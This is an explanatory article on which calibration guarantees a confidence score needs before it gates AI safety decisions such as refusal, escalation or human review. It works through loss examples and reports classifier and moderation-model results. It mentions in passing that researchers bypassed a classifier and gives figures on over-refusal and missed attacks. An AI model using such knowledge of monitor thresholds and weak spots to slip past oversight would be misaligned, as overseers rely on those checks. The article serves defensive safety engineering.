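# Which calibration guarantees a confidence score needs before it gates an AI safety decision

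## How does a confidence score trigger a refusal, an escalation or a human review?

Many AI systems score each request before they respond to it. The score, usually between 0 and 1, may estimate how likely the request is to be harmful or how likely the system's answer is to be right. A simple rule, called a gate, turns the score into an action: answer, refuse, pass the request to another model, or hold it for a person to review. A score at which the gate switches from one action to another is called a threshold. Companies that run large language models use gates mainly to prevent misuse, such as attempts to get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

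A gate can miss a harmful case or raise a false alarm by flagging or refusing a harmless one. Moving its threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, so whoever sets it needs to know how often cases with a given score are harmful. If the score is calibrated, it equals that frequency, so 3 percent of the cases with a score of 0.03 turn out to be harmful. Researchers have proposed several variants of calibration, including decision calibration, multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability, which differ in what they guarantee and how much labelled data they need. The choice among them depends on how the gate uses the score.

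### From a case to an action

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a gate that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user sends a message and the model starts to reply. As it generates text, a small classifier called a probe reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output, and produces a running score for harm. While the score stays below a threshold, the reply continues. Once the score rises above it, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two results:

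z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The system refuses if the combined score is high enough. Anthropic ran this gate for a month in a shadow deployment, where the system scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal, or roughly one for every 110 escalations.

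That ratio is acceptable here because, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation and the user never notices. The same ratio would be intolerable if every escalation annoyed a user, so the right threshold depends on what happens to the cases above it.

The label comes last, when an expert, an auditor or a complaining user establishes whether a case was harmful. The operator can then compare scores with outcomes. Most cases never get a label, and those that do are rarely a random sample, since people look hardest at the cases a gate has already flagged.

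### Where the score comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An operator can prompt it to classify a request as "harmful" or "harmless", then divide the probability of "harmful" by the total for the two words. The resulting score measures how the model would continue the text and need not match the frequency of harm. The operator can also ask the model to write down a percentage, even without access to token probabilities. These percentages tend to be round numbers, which makes them hard to use for a gate with a threshold at 1 percent.

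A probe takes a more direct route. In the simplest design of Cunningham and colleagues, the score is

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where ψ is a list of activations, W and b are numbers that training fits to labelled examples, and σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Probes are cheap because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost of a probe at about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

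The probe's score lies between 0 and 1, but Cunningham and colleagues deliberately trained it in a way that stops it from being the probability that an exchange will prove harmful. The labels describe whole exchanges, while the probe has to score each exchange as it unfolds. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless passage and only one later turns harmful. Standard training would push the score on the shared opening towards 0.5, which is the correct probability that an exchange with this opening ends badly. But a single high score blocks everything after it, so they weighted the training towards passages where the probe already gives high scores and let harmless openings score low, which produced a better detector.

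### Three gates of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or about distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor). When a classifier fires, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, writes the response instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find false alarms. It reported that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback, but rates varied widely by task. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, while another tester, Vals AI, met refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

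Anthropic set these thresholds low on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but have some small chance of being harmful, which the cybersecurity classifiers block anyway. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. Two months after launch, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to trigger less often, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in testing. These figures all measure how often the classifiers fire or block. A "small chance of being harmful" is a claim about the probability of harm, and evidence that the scores are calibrated would have to include the share of requests at a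 given score that were in fact harmful, which none of the three announcements gives.

Google DeepMind's gate for Gemini applies two thresholds to a probe's score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests it on requests for help with cyberattacks. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A prompted language model decides the cases in between and returns a verdict without a score. Sending about 8 percent of cases to the language model gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. The main results are again error rates at chosen thresholds. On its own, the selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts. It missed 8.6 percent of short attacks and 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

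OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a gate whose response to a flag depends on the product. Classifiers check the reasoning and actions of the model Astra for unauthorised behaviour and can pause a task. Users of ChatGPT or of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may then have to review the action before it continues. For customers who reach the model through the programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI writes that it will "keep calibrating these safeguards" to reduce interruptions, but gives no calibration figures in the statistical sense. The word has more than one meaning in this literature. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that they set a classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, which is possible with any score, even one that is not statistically calibrated.

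### Costs and thresholds

A numerical example helps show what a gate requires of its score. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, answering a harmful request has a loss of 100, refusing a harmless one has a loss of 5, and sending a request to a reviewer has a loss of 1. Everything else has a loss of 0. Assume also that the reviewer is always right, although real reviewers are not.

Suppose the loss is 100 for answering a harmful request, 5 for refusing a harmless one, and 1 for any review. If a request is harmful with probability p, the expected loss is 100p for answering and 5(1 − p) for refusing. Answering therefore has a lower expected loss than review when 100p < 1, or p < 0.01, and refusing does when 5(1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.80. The gate should therefore allow an answer when p is below 0.01, refuse when p is above 0.80, and send all other requests to review.

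| Harm probability p | Answer: 100p | Review | Refuse: 5(1 − p) | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 1 | 4.98 | answer |
| 0.05 | 5.00 | 1 | 4.75 | review |
| 0.50 | 50.00 | 1 | 2.50 | review |
| 0.90 | 90.00 | 1 | 0.50 | refuse |

Without a reviewer, there would be a single threshold at about 0.048, where 100p = 5(1 − p). Because review has a low expected loss of 1, adding it replaces that threshold with a wide band from 0.01 to 0.80, most of which lies above 0.048. Errors near the lower edge of the band are much more serious. Answering a request whose true harm probability is 0.03, which is 0.02 above the lower edge, has an expected loss of 3, or 2 more than review. Refusing a request whose true harm probability is 0.78, which is 0.02 below the upper edge, has an expected loss of 1.10, only 0.10 more than review.

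Kramár and colleagues chose the Gemini gate's thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. These weights are consistent with treating a miss as worse than a false alarm, because they multiply rates and attacks are rare. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 100 and a false alarm a loss of 5. If a share π of requests is harmful, the expected loss per request for a gate with no reviewer is 100π times its miss rate plus 5(1 − π) times its false alarm rate. The weight on the false alarm rate is then ten times the weight on the miss rate, as in the Gemini gate, when π is about 1 in 200. At that share, the Gemini weights are consistent with counting each miss as twenty times worse than each false alarm. If attacks are rarer, they imply that a miss is worse still.

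### What the score has to estimate

Comparing 100p, 1 and 5(1 − p) is valid only if p is the probability that the request is harmful. Other quantities are also called confidence, but using them as p gives wrong answers.

A confidence score can be the probability that the system's answer is correct. This is a sensible basis for sending hard medical or legal questions to an expert, but it doesn't measure the risk of misuse. A model may be nearly certain to answer a question about nerve agents correctly, and that accuracy makes the answer more dangerous.

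Another is verdict confidence, the probability that a model gives to the label it chose, or max(p, 1 − p) when there are two labels. Requests with harm probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 both get a confidence of 0.95, the first for the verdict "harmless" and the second for "harmful". Under the losses given above, the gate should review the first request and refuse the second. A rule that follows any verdict with confidence above 0.9 would answer the first request, for an average loss of 5, compared with 1 for review.

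A score may also estimate whether a second opinion would improve the outcome. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) defines the delegation value of a case as the probability that an expert model gives to the true label, minus the probability that a lightweight probe gives to it. In one example, about an MRI report, the probe correctly gave a score of 0.051 for high stakes and the expert wrongly gave almost 1. The delegation value was −0.95, so escalation would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The probe's uncertainty can't be used to detect this, because it contains no information about the expert. The running example avoids the problem because its reviewer is infallible. The net benefit of review there is the smaller of 100p and 5(1 − p), minus 1 for the review itself, which depends only on p.

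### Calibration and ranking

Let y be 1 if a case is harmful and 0 if it is not. A score p is calibrated if

E[y | p] = p

for every value of p that occurs. The left side is the average of y over all cases with that score, which is the share of them that are harmful.

Among cases with score p, the true average loss from answering is 100 · E[y | p]. Calibration makes this equal to 100p, the figure used to set the threshold. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows more generally that a decision maker who treats a calibrated score as the true probability does at least as well, on average, as anyone else who sees only that score. Calibration also makes the average loss predictable from the scores alone, before any labels come in.

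"Only that score" is a serious restriction. Simeone points out that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if it ignores its input and always returns the base rate, the overall share of positive cases. Suppose that 0.5 percent of requests are harmful and every request gets the score 0.005. The gate answers every request, including all the harmful ones, and the average loss is 0.5 per request, as expected from the scores. If 2 percent are harmful and every request gets 0.02, the gate sends every request to review, for a loss of 1 per request.

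A score can also rank cases perfectly but be miscalibrated. If 2 percent of requests are still harmful, and each scores 0.008 while every harmless request scores 0.001, all the scores fall below 0.01. The gate therefore answers every request, and its average loss is 2 per request, twice the loss with the uninformative score. Read as probabilities, the scores imply a loss of about 0.11. Unlike the base-rate score, this one is easy to repair. Recalibration, which changes scores after training to match observed frequencies, would map 0.008 to 1 and 0.001 to 0, reducing the loss to zero.

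An operator who sets a threshold by refusal rate, as Cunningham and colleagues do, relies only on how the scores rank cases. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the same cases above the threshold. This is a reasonable way to run a gate, but the score no longer indicates the consequences of choosing a different threshold. Pona and colleagues describe another drawback of relying on ranking, in an earlier monitoring system. Because safety probes are known to be miscalibrated, that system ranked inputs by uncertainty within a batch and escalated a fixed number of them, so it could not route any request until the whole batch had arrived.

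Nobody can verify E[y | p] = p at every score with finitely many labels, so evaluators usually measure the expected calibration error instead, which averages the gaps between score and observed frequency.

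## What does a low expected calibration error tell you about a gate?

In symbols, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = E[ |E[y | p] − p| ]

Expected calibration error weights the gap at each score by that score's share of cases, so a large gap at a rare score adds very little. The formula also doesn't depend on where a gate's thresholds lie or how much harm its errors cause.

### Measuring and reducing ECE

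Because most scores occur only once in a labelled sample, evaluators usually sort the cases into bins, such as ten intervals of equal width, and compare averages. If n_m of the n cases fall in bin m, then

binned ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |average outcome in bin m − average score in bin m|

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this estimate with 15 bins to show that neural networks of the time were often overconfident. Their score was verdict confidence, so the outcome was whether the verdict was right. A 110-layer network that sorted small images into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5 percent. They suggest that large networks become overconfident because, once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by raising its confidence.

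Their remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts only one number, the temperature T. With two labels, it replaces a score whose logit is z with σ(z/T). A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. The evaluator chooses the T that makes the labels of held-out cases most probable. For the 110-layer network, this cut ECE to 1.3 percent.

Temperature scaling divides logits by a positive number, which preserves their signs and order. With two labels, it therefore changes neither the verdicts nor the ranking of cases. It may still change what a gate does if the gate's threshold isn't 0.5. In the running example, T = 2.7 raises a score of 0.005 to 0.12, which moves a request from answer to review. The operator could get the same result by keeping the original scores and moving the threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and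 colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches are equivalent for two-action decisions as long as the true frequency never falls when the score rises.

### How ECE limits avoidable losses

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, relate ECE to the losses of someone who trusts the score. This user treats each score as the true probability, takes the best action for it, and later learns the outcomes. With hindsight, the user might have done better by consistently replacing one action with another, for example by reviewing every request that the gate answered. The average improvement from the best set of replacements is the swap regret:

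swap regret = max over s of the average of [U(s(a), y) − U(a, y)]

Here a is the action taken, U is the payoff, and s is a rule that replaces each action with an action, possibly the same one. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest swap regret that trusting the score can cause in any decision task with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated score. Hu and Wu show that

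ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE

The upper bound follows from comparing any two actions. The difference between their expected payoffs is linear in the probability of harm, with a slope between -2 and 2 because every payoff lies between 0 and 1. If the score were right, the user's action would be at least as good as the alternative. At the true frequency, it can therefore be worse by at most twice the gap between score and frequency. The average gap is the ECE, so the average loss is at most twice the ECE.

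The lower bound means that a score with an ECE of 0.1 causes an avoidable loss of at least 0.01 in some task. CDL can be nearly that small when the scores are spread out and each is slightly wrong, since any one threshold affects only the few cases close to it. When the scores are bunched together, a single threshold can put all of them on the wrong side, so CDL is of the same order as ECE. Gates for rare harms are closer to the second case, because most requests score near zero, where the threshold for answering also lies.

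A low ECE therefore guarantees a limit on the avoidable loss for every possible set of payoffs. But that limit is proportional to the largest possible loss. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 multiplies the avoidable loss by 100 and leaves ECE unchanged. In the running example, where a miss has a loss of 100, the upper bound on the avoidable loss is 200 · ECE per request. At an ECE of 0.005, the bound is 1 per request, the same as the loss from reviewing everything. The recalibrated image classifier's ECE of 0.013 would give a bound of 2.6. If a miss had a loss of 10,000, the bound would reach 1 at an ECE of 0.00005.

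### A tiny ECE and a large loss

Suppose that a gate with the losses of the running example receives 1,000,000 requests, which have only two different scores.

| Score | Requests | Harmful if the score is right | Actually harmful | True loss if answered | Loss if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 990,000 | 990 | 990 | 99,000 | 990,000 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 50 | 500 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

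The score of 0.001 is exactly right. The score of 0.005 is too low by a factor of ten, since 5 percent of the requests with that score are harmful. Only 1 percent of all requests have that score, so the ECE is 0.01 × 0.045 = 0.00045.

Both scores are below 0.01, so the gate answers every request. The total loss estimated from the scores is 104,000, but the true loss is 149,000. Reviewing the 10,000 underestimated requests would have reduced the loss on them from 50,000 to 10,000.

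Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a formula for this kind of loss when there are two actions. At a given score, miscalibration causes no loss if the action is still the right one. Otherwise, the loss is the distance between the true frequency and the correct threshold, multiplied by a factor that depends on the payoffs. For the choice between answering and reviewing, the factor is 100, so the loss is 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4 for each of the 10,000 requests.

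The formula also shows how ECE can overstate the loss from miscalibration. Suppose the 10,000 requests had a score of 0.02 and half of them were harmful. The ECE would be 0.0048, more than ten times higher, but the avoidable loss would be zero because review is the best action at both 0.02 and 0.50. Hu and Wu give a similar example about carrying an umbrella, in which the forecasts have an ECE of 0.2 but cause no loss.

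The saving of 40,000 is consistent with the bound. Dividing all losses by 100 puts them between 0 and 1, and the saving becomes 0.0004 per request, below the limit of 2 × 0.00045 = 0.0009. However, this gate's swap regret is zero, because the gate always answers, and replacing "answer" with "review" throughout would raise the loss to 1,000,000. Saving the 40,000 requires treating a score of 0.005 differently from a score of 0.001. Hu and Wu define a second kind of regret that allows this, and it has the same limit of 2 · ECE.

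Bins can hide the problem completely. Suppose that only 540 of the 990,000 lowest-scoring requests were harmful, instead of 990. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000,000 requests fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1, where the average score and the frequency of harm are both 0.00104. The binned ECE is zero and the forecast loss is exactly right, yet reviewing the same 10,000 requests would still save 40,000. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that ECE after rounding limits the regret of a user who rounds each score in the same way before acting. Such a user would treat all 1,000,000 requests alike, and so could not review only the 10,000.

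For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. With one bin per score in the table, it would be 0.045, a hundred times the ECE. This makes the bad score much easier to notice, but the measure still does not take the thresholds into account. A gap of 0.045 between a score of 0.300 and a frequency of 0.345 would have no effect on this gate.

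Of the 149,000 in true loss in the table, 99,000 comes from the 990 harmful requests with a score of 0.001. That score is perfectly calibrated, so miscalibration doesn't explain this loss. Like the base-rate score, it doesn't separate these requests from the harmless ones.

### Evidence from moderation models

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested how ECE relates to the errors of real moderation systems. Hu took 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, from each of seven public benchmarks: BeaverTails (prompts with responses), XSTest (including harmless prompts that look dangerous), Ethics (descriptions of everyday actions), WildGuard (including attempts to evade safeguards), Aegis (a detailed list of harms), ToxiChat (dialogue) and ToxiGen (statements about social groups).

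Hu tested six general-purpose open-weight models and four dedicated guards, which are models trained to detect harmful content. Each general-purpose model chose between A (flag) and B (do not flag). Hu calculated verdict confidence from the probabilities of the two letters, and the ECE figures here are based on that score. On average, these models had a confidence of 94 percent and were right 74 percent of the time.

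| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Error rate with no review | Error rate on the rest after review of the least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
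| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |

OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models but missed more than half of the harmful items. (Qwen2.5-32B is unranked because Hu ran it only once and at mixed numerical precision.) This is possible because a low ECE requires only that confidence match accuracy, and OLMo was less confident than the others. A model that called every item harmless with a confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero on a balanced test and miss every harmful item.

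OLMo's figure also hides large differences between benchmarks. The model missed 94 percent of the harmful items on BeaverTails and had an ECE of 0.446 there, compared with 0.039 on Aegis. Its ECE averages 0.172 over the seven benchmarks but is 0.127 when all the items are pooled, because overconfidence on one benchmark can offset underconfidence on another within the same bin.

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. It didn't change any verdicts or the ranking of items by confidence, so the miss rates, false alarm rates and benefits of review stayed the same. After scaling, OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B had almost equal ECEs of 0.048 and 0.051. But when the least confident half of the items went to a reviewer, OLMo got 24.7 percent of the remaining items wrong, compared with 8.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

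Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.118 after temperature scaling. It flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, and temperature scaling can make such a model less confident but can't correct its wrong verdicts. Correcting them would also require shifting the logits, which Platt scaling, an older method that replaces the logit z with az + b, can do.

Reviewing the least confident half of the items helped every model. Reviewing a random half would leave the error rate on the rest unchanged on average, so the gain is the difference between the last two columns of the table. It ranges from 7.4 percentage points for OLMo to 13.5 for Mistral. Neither the original ECE nor accuracy predicts these gains well. The gain depends on whether a model is less confident on the items it gets wrong.

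Hu also asked each of the six models to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For every model, the stated confidence had a lower ECE than the confidence from token probabilities but was worse at picking out errors for review. OLMo's ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.040, while its error rate, averaged over all possible amounts of review, rose from 24.6 to 30.5 percent. For all six models, an operator who chose the score with the lower ECE would have chosen the one that was worse at finding errors to review.

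The guards were better calibrated on average, and all four raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model. Hu left out the Ethics benchmark for this comparison because the guards were not built to judge everyday morality.

| System | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
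| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

WildGuard and Aegis had the lowest ECEs among the guards and also missed the fewest harmful items, so ECE isn't always misleading. Both had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

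### Which moderator is cheapest?

To compare moderators for a given use, Hu weights their two error rates in the same way as the expected loss of a gate with no reviewer, but counts in units of one false alarm:

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

FA and Miss are the two error rates, π is again the share of content that is harmful, and λ is the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. The formula does not include ECE. Hu finds that Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest weighted error of the general-purpose models in most conditions, but OLMo has the lowest when harmful content is rare, because it raises few false alarms.

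With the running example's losses of 100 and 5 and no reviewer, λ is 20. If 0.5 percent of requests are harmful, R is 0.15 for OLMo and 0.19 for Qwen2.5-32B. A gate that never flags anything has an R of only 0.10, so it would be better than using either model. Llama Guard 3 has an R of 0.08, despite missing a third of the harmful items. WildGuard has a lower ECE and far fewer misses, but its R is 0.14. The figures for the four models assume that their error rates in real traffic would match those on the benchmarks.

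Small changes to the prompt can alter a model's miss and false alarm rates. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo went from missing 80 percent of the harmful items on the Ethics benchmark to missing 2 percent, and its false alarm rate rose from 3 to 73 percent. The main type of error changed on some benchmarks for two of the four models tested, Gemma and OLMo. OLMo therefore misses harmful content partly because it tends to choose option B, which originally meant "do not flag".

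### Why calibration by true class is the wrong requirement

Hu also calculates ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. OLMo's is 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones, while Llama's is 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. These figures are useful for diagnosis because they show that OLMo makes its overconfident errors mostly on harmful content, while Llama makes them mostly on harmless content.

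Even a perfectly calibrated score can fail a test that requires low calibration error on harmful and harmless cases separately. Suppose 1,000 cases have a calibrated score of 0.2, so 200 of them are harmful. All 1,000 get the verdict "harmless" with a confidence of 0.8. The verdict is right for all 800 harmless cases, so the gap between confidence and accuracy there is 0.2. It is wrong for all 200 harmful cases, where the gap is 0.8. A calibrated score that produces some wrong verdicts can pass only if its values are spread symmetrically around 0.5. In this example, another 1,000 cases with a score of 0.8 would cancel out the gaps.

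Calibration compares cases with the same score, which is available when the gate acts, while calibration by true class compares cases with the same outcome, which is still unknown then. Calibration by true class becomes even stricter if the score is the probability of harm instead of confidence in the verdict, because every harmful case would need a score of 1 and every harmless case a score of 0.

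Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, describe how the two kinds of error are related when a score is calibrated. Let μ be the share of cases that are harmful. Then

average of (1 − p) over harmful cases = ((1 − μ)/μ) · average of p over harmless cases

Both sides are positive unless the score is perfect. If 0.5 percent of cases are harmful, the factor (1 − μ)/μ is 199. A calibrated score that averages 0.001 on harmless cases must then average about 0.80 on harmful ones, which is 0.20 short of certainty. When harm is rare, a calibrated score can therefore look much too low on harmful cases.

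Minimizing both averages can also favor overconfident predictors. In an example from *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), the best possible predictor, which outputs the true probabilities, has an average error of 0.58 on negative cases. Another predictor lowers this to 0.3 by overstating its confidence.

### Balanced tests and real traffic

About half of the items in *Safety-Flag* are harmful, which makes it easy to compare false alarms with misses. But a score calibrated on this mixture won't be calibrated where harm is rare. Suppose only 0.5 percent of real requests are harmful, and that harmful and harmless requests otherwise resemble those in the test. The odds of harm at every score are then 199 times lower. A score of 0.5 on the balanced test corresponds to a true probability of 0.005, and a true probability of 0.01, the running example's threshold, corresponds to a score of about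 0.67. An operator who still applied the 0.01 threshold directly to the score would send to review many requests that the gate should answer.

The five ranked models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the test covers only single exchanges in English. The test therefore provides little evidence about the much larger systems that AI companies now protect with purpose-built classifiers. Hu included two commercial OpenAI models for reference. GPT-4.1 mini missed 24.9 percent of harmful items and had an ECE of 0.146. GPT-5.4 mini missed 19.4 percent, but Hu could not calculate a comparable ECE because OpenAI does not provide the model's token probabilities.

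## What does decision calibration guarantee for a gate with a few actions?

The gate in the running example reviews every request with a score between 0.01 and 0.80, so scores of 0.02 and 0.60 have the same effect. This gate therefore doesn't need full calibration, which requires the right frequency at every score. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines decision calibration, which depends on the decisions people make with a score.

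### The definition and its two consequences

A decision rule δ turns a score p into an action, and ℓ(y, a) is the loss from action a when the outcome is y. Now replace each real outcome y with a simulated outcome ŷ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A score is decision calibrated for a set of losses and a set of decision rules if

E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(p))]

for every ℓ and δ in those sets. The left side is the forecast loss, which an operator can compute from the scores alone. The right side is the true loss, which depends on the real outcomes. Zhao and colleagues mostly consider rules that are best for some loss in the set, meaning that they choose the action with the lowest expected loss if the score is right.

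The operator therefore knows the average loss in advance. Zhao and colleagues consider a hospital that never learns what happened to some of its patients. An AI company that labels only a small share of its traffic is in the same position.

Decision calibration also means that operators have no reason to adopt a rule designed for someone else's losses. Suppose a miss has a loss of 100 for one company and 1,000 for another, which therefore answers only when the score is below 0.001. Under the first company's losses, its own rule has the lower loss forecast from the scores. Decision calibration makes the forecasts for both rules correct, so the first company's rule is at least as good for it in practice. Zhao and colleagues call this property "no regret". It weakens gradually when calibration is imperfect. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues,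 2025) shows that if the forecasts are wrong by at most ε, the operator's own rule is at most 2ε worse than any other rule in the set.

If the set contains only one loss, no regret guarantees nothing, because it compares the best rule for that loss with itself. Both guarantees concern averages over all cases, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can't use them to promise any individual patient a low expected loss. The rules being compared use only the score and no other information about the case.

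### Verdict confidence and harm probability

Zhao and colleagues prove that three older kinds of calibration are each equivalent to decision calibration for a particular set of losses.

| What is calibrated | Losses for which this is equivalent to decision calibration |
|---|---|
| Verdict confidence | 0 for the right label, 1 for any wrong label, β for "I don't know" |
| The probability of each class, taken separately | separate penalties for false alarms and misses on one class, with an option to abstain |
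| The whole list of class probabilities | every loss |

For the losses in the first row, the best rule gives a verdict when confidence is above a threshold of 1 − β and otherwise abstains. The forecast loss is correct if average confidence equals accuracy among the cases above that threshold. If this holds for every β, it also holds for the cases between two nearby thresholds, because those are the cases above the lower threshold minus the cases above the higher one. Confidence therefore matches accuracy at every level, which is the definition of calibrated verdict confidence.

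These losses treat all errors alike, so they do not suit the running example. Suppose that 10,000 requests have a harm probability score of 0.005 and another 10,000 have a score of 0.995. The gate answers the first group and refuses the second, with a verdict confidence of 0.995 for every request. If that confidence is calibrated, exactly 100 of the 20,000 verdicts are wrong, but any number of those 100 could be misses. The total loss could therefore be anywhere from 500, if all are false alarms, to 10,000, if all are misses.

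A gate whose misses are worse than its false alarms therefore needs a calibrated harm probability. With two labels, the last two rows of the table both amount to this requirement, because p determines the probability of each label. Hu measured the ECE of moderation models on verdict confidence, so even an ECE of zero in that test would not have guaranteed a reliable forecast loss for such a gate.

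### The condition for one known gate

When y is either 0 or 1, the loss from any action is a linear function of y:

ℓ(y, a) = ℓ(0, a) + [ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a)] · y

Taking the average for real and simulated outcomes and subtracting gives the error in the forecast:

true loss − forecast loss = Σ_a [ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a)] · E[(y − p) · 1{action a}]

The term 1{action a} is 1 when the gate takes action a and 0 otherwise. The expectation is therefore the harm beyond what the scores forecast in cases where the gate takes action a, as a share of all cases. The factor in front of it weights that error.

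| Action | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Suppose the scores underestimate the number of harmful requests by one per 1,000. If the gate answers these requests, the true loss is 0.1 per request higher than forecast. If it refuses them, the true loss is 0.005 per request lower than forecast, because there are fewer false alarms than expected.

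Errors among reviewed requests don't affect the forecast, but only because the reviewer is infallible. Simeone points out that an evaluator can either give deferral a fixed loss or count the loss from the final decision. If the reviewer let through one harmful request in ten, the loss from reviewing a harmful request would be 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11, and the weight for review would rise from 0 to 10.

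For a single loss, the definition of Zhao and colleagues requires only that the weighted errors add up to zero, so errors in different regions can cancel. Requiring accurate forecasts for every loss with the same number of actions rules this out. It forces the error to be zero in each region separately:

E[(y − p) · 1{action a}] = 0 for every action a

Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, use a condition of this kind because it also eliminates swap regret. Scores in the review region run from 0.01 to 0.80, so their average must lie between those limits. If the share of reviewed requests that are harmful equals the average score, that share also lies between the limits, and review is the best single action for the whole region. Without this condition, the harmful share could be only 0.5 percent, for example. The forecast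 loss of 1 per review would still be right, but answering all of these requests instead would halve the loss.

Zhao and colleagues use the same reasoning to simplify the score. They replace each score with the average score in its action region, which gives a fully calibrated score with at most one value per action and leaves the gate's decisions unchanged.

### An accurate forecast can leave an avoidable loss

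The simplified score also shows how little decision calibration requires. In the last section's example, the gate answered 990,000 requests whose score of 0.001 was correct and 10,000 whose score of 0.005 was ten times too low. The true loss of 149,000 exceeded the forecast by 45,000, which matches the formula's result for 450 unexpected harmful requests with a weight of 100 each.

The operator can correct the average in the answer region by adding 0.00045 to every score. The two scores become 0.00145 and 0.00545, and the forecast loss rises to exactly 149,000. The score is now decision calibrated for this gate. But both scores are still below 0.01, so the gate sends none of the 10,000 requests to review, even though reviewing them would reduce the loss by 40,000. The correction also makes the score of the other 990,000 requests slightly too high, and ECE nearly doubles, from 0.00045 to 0.00089.

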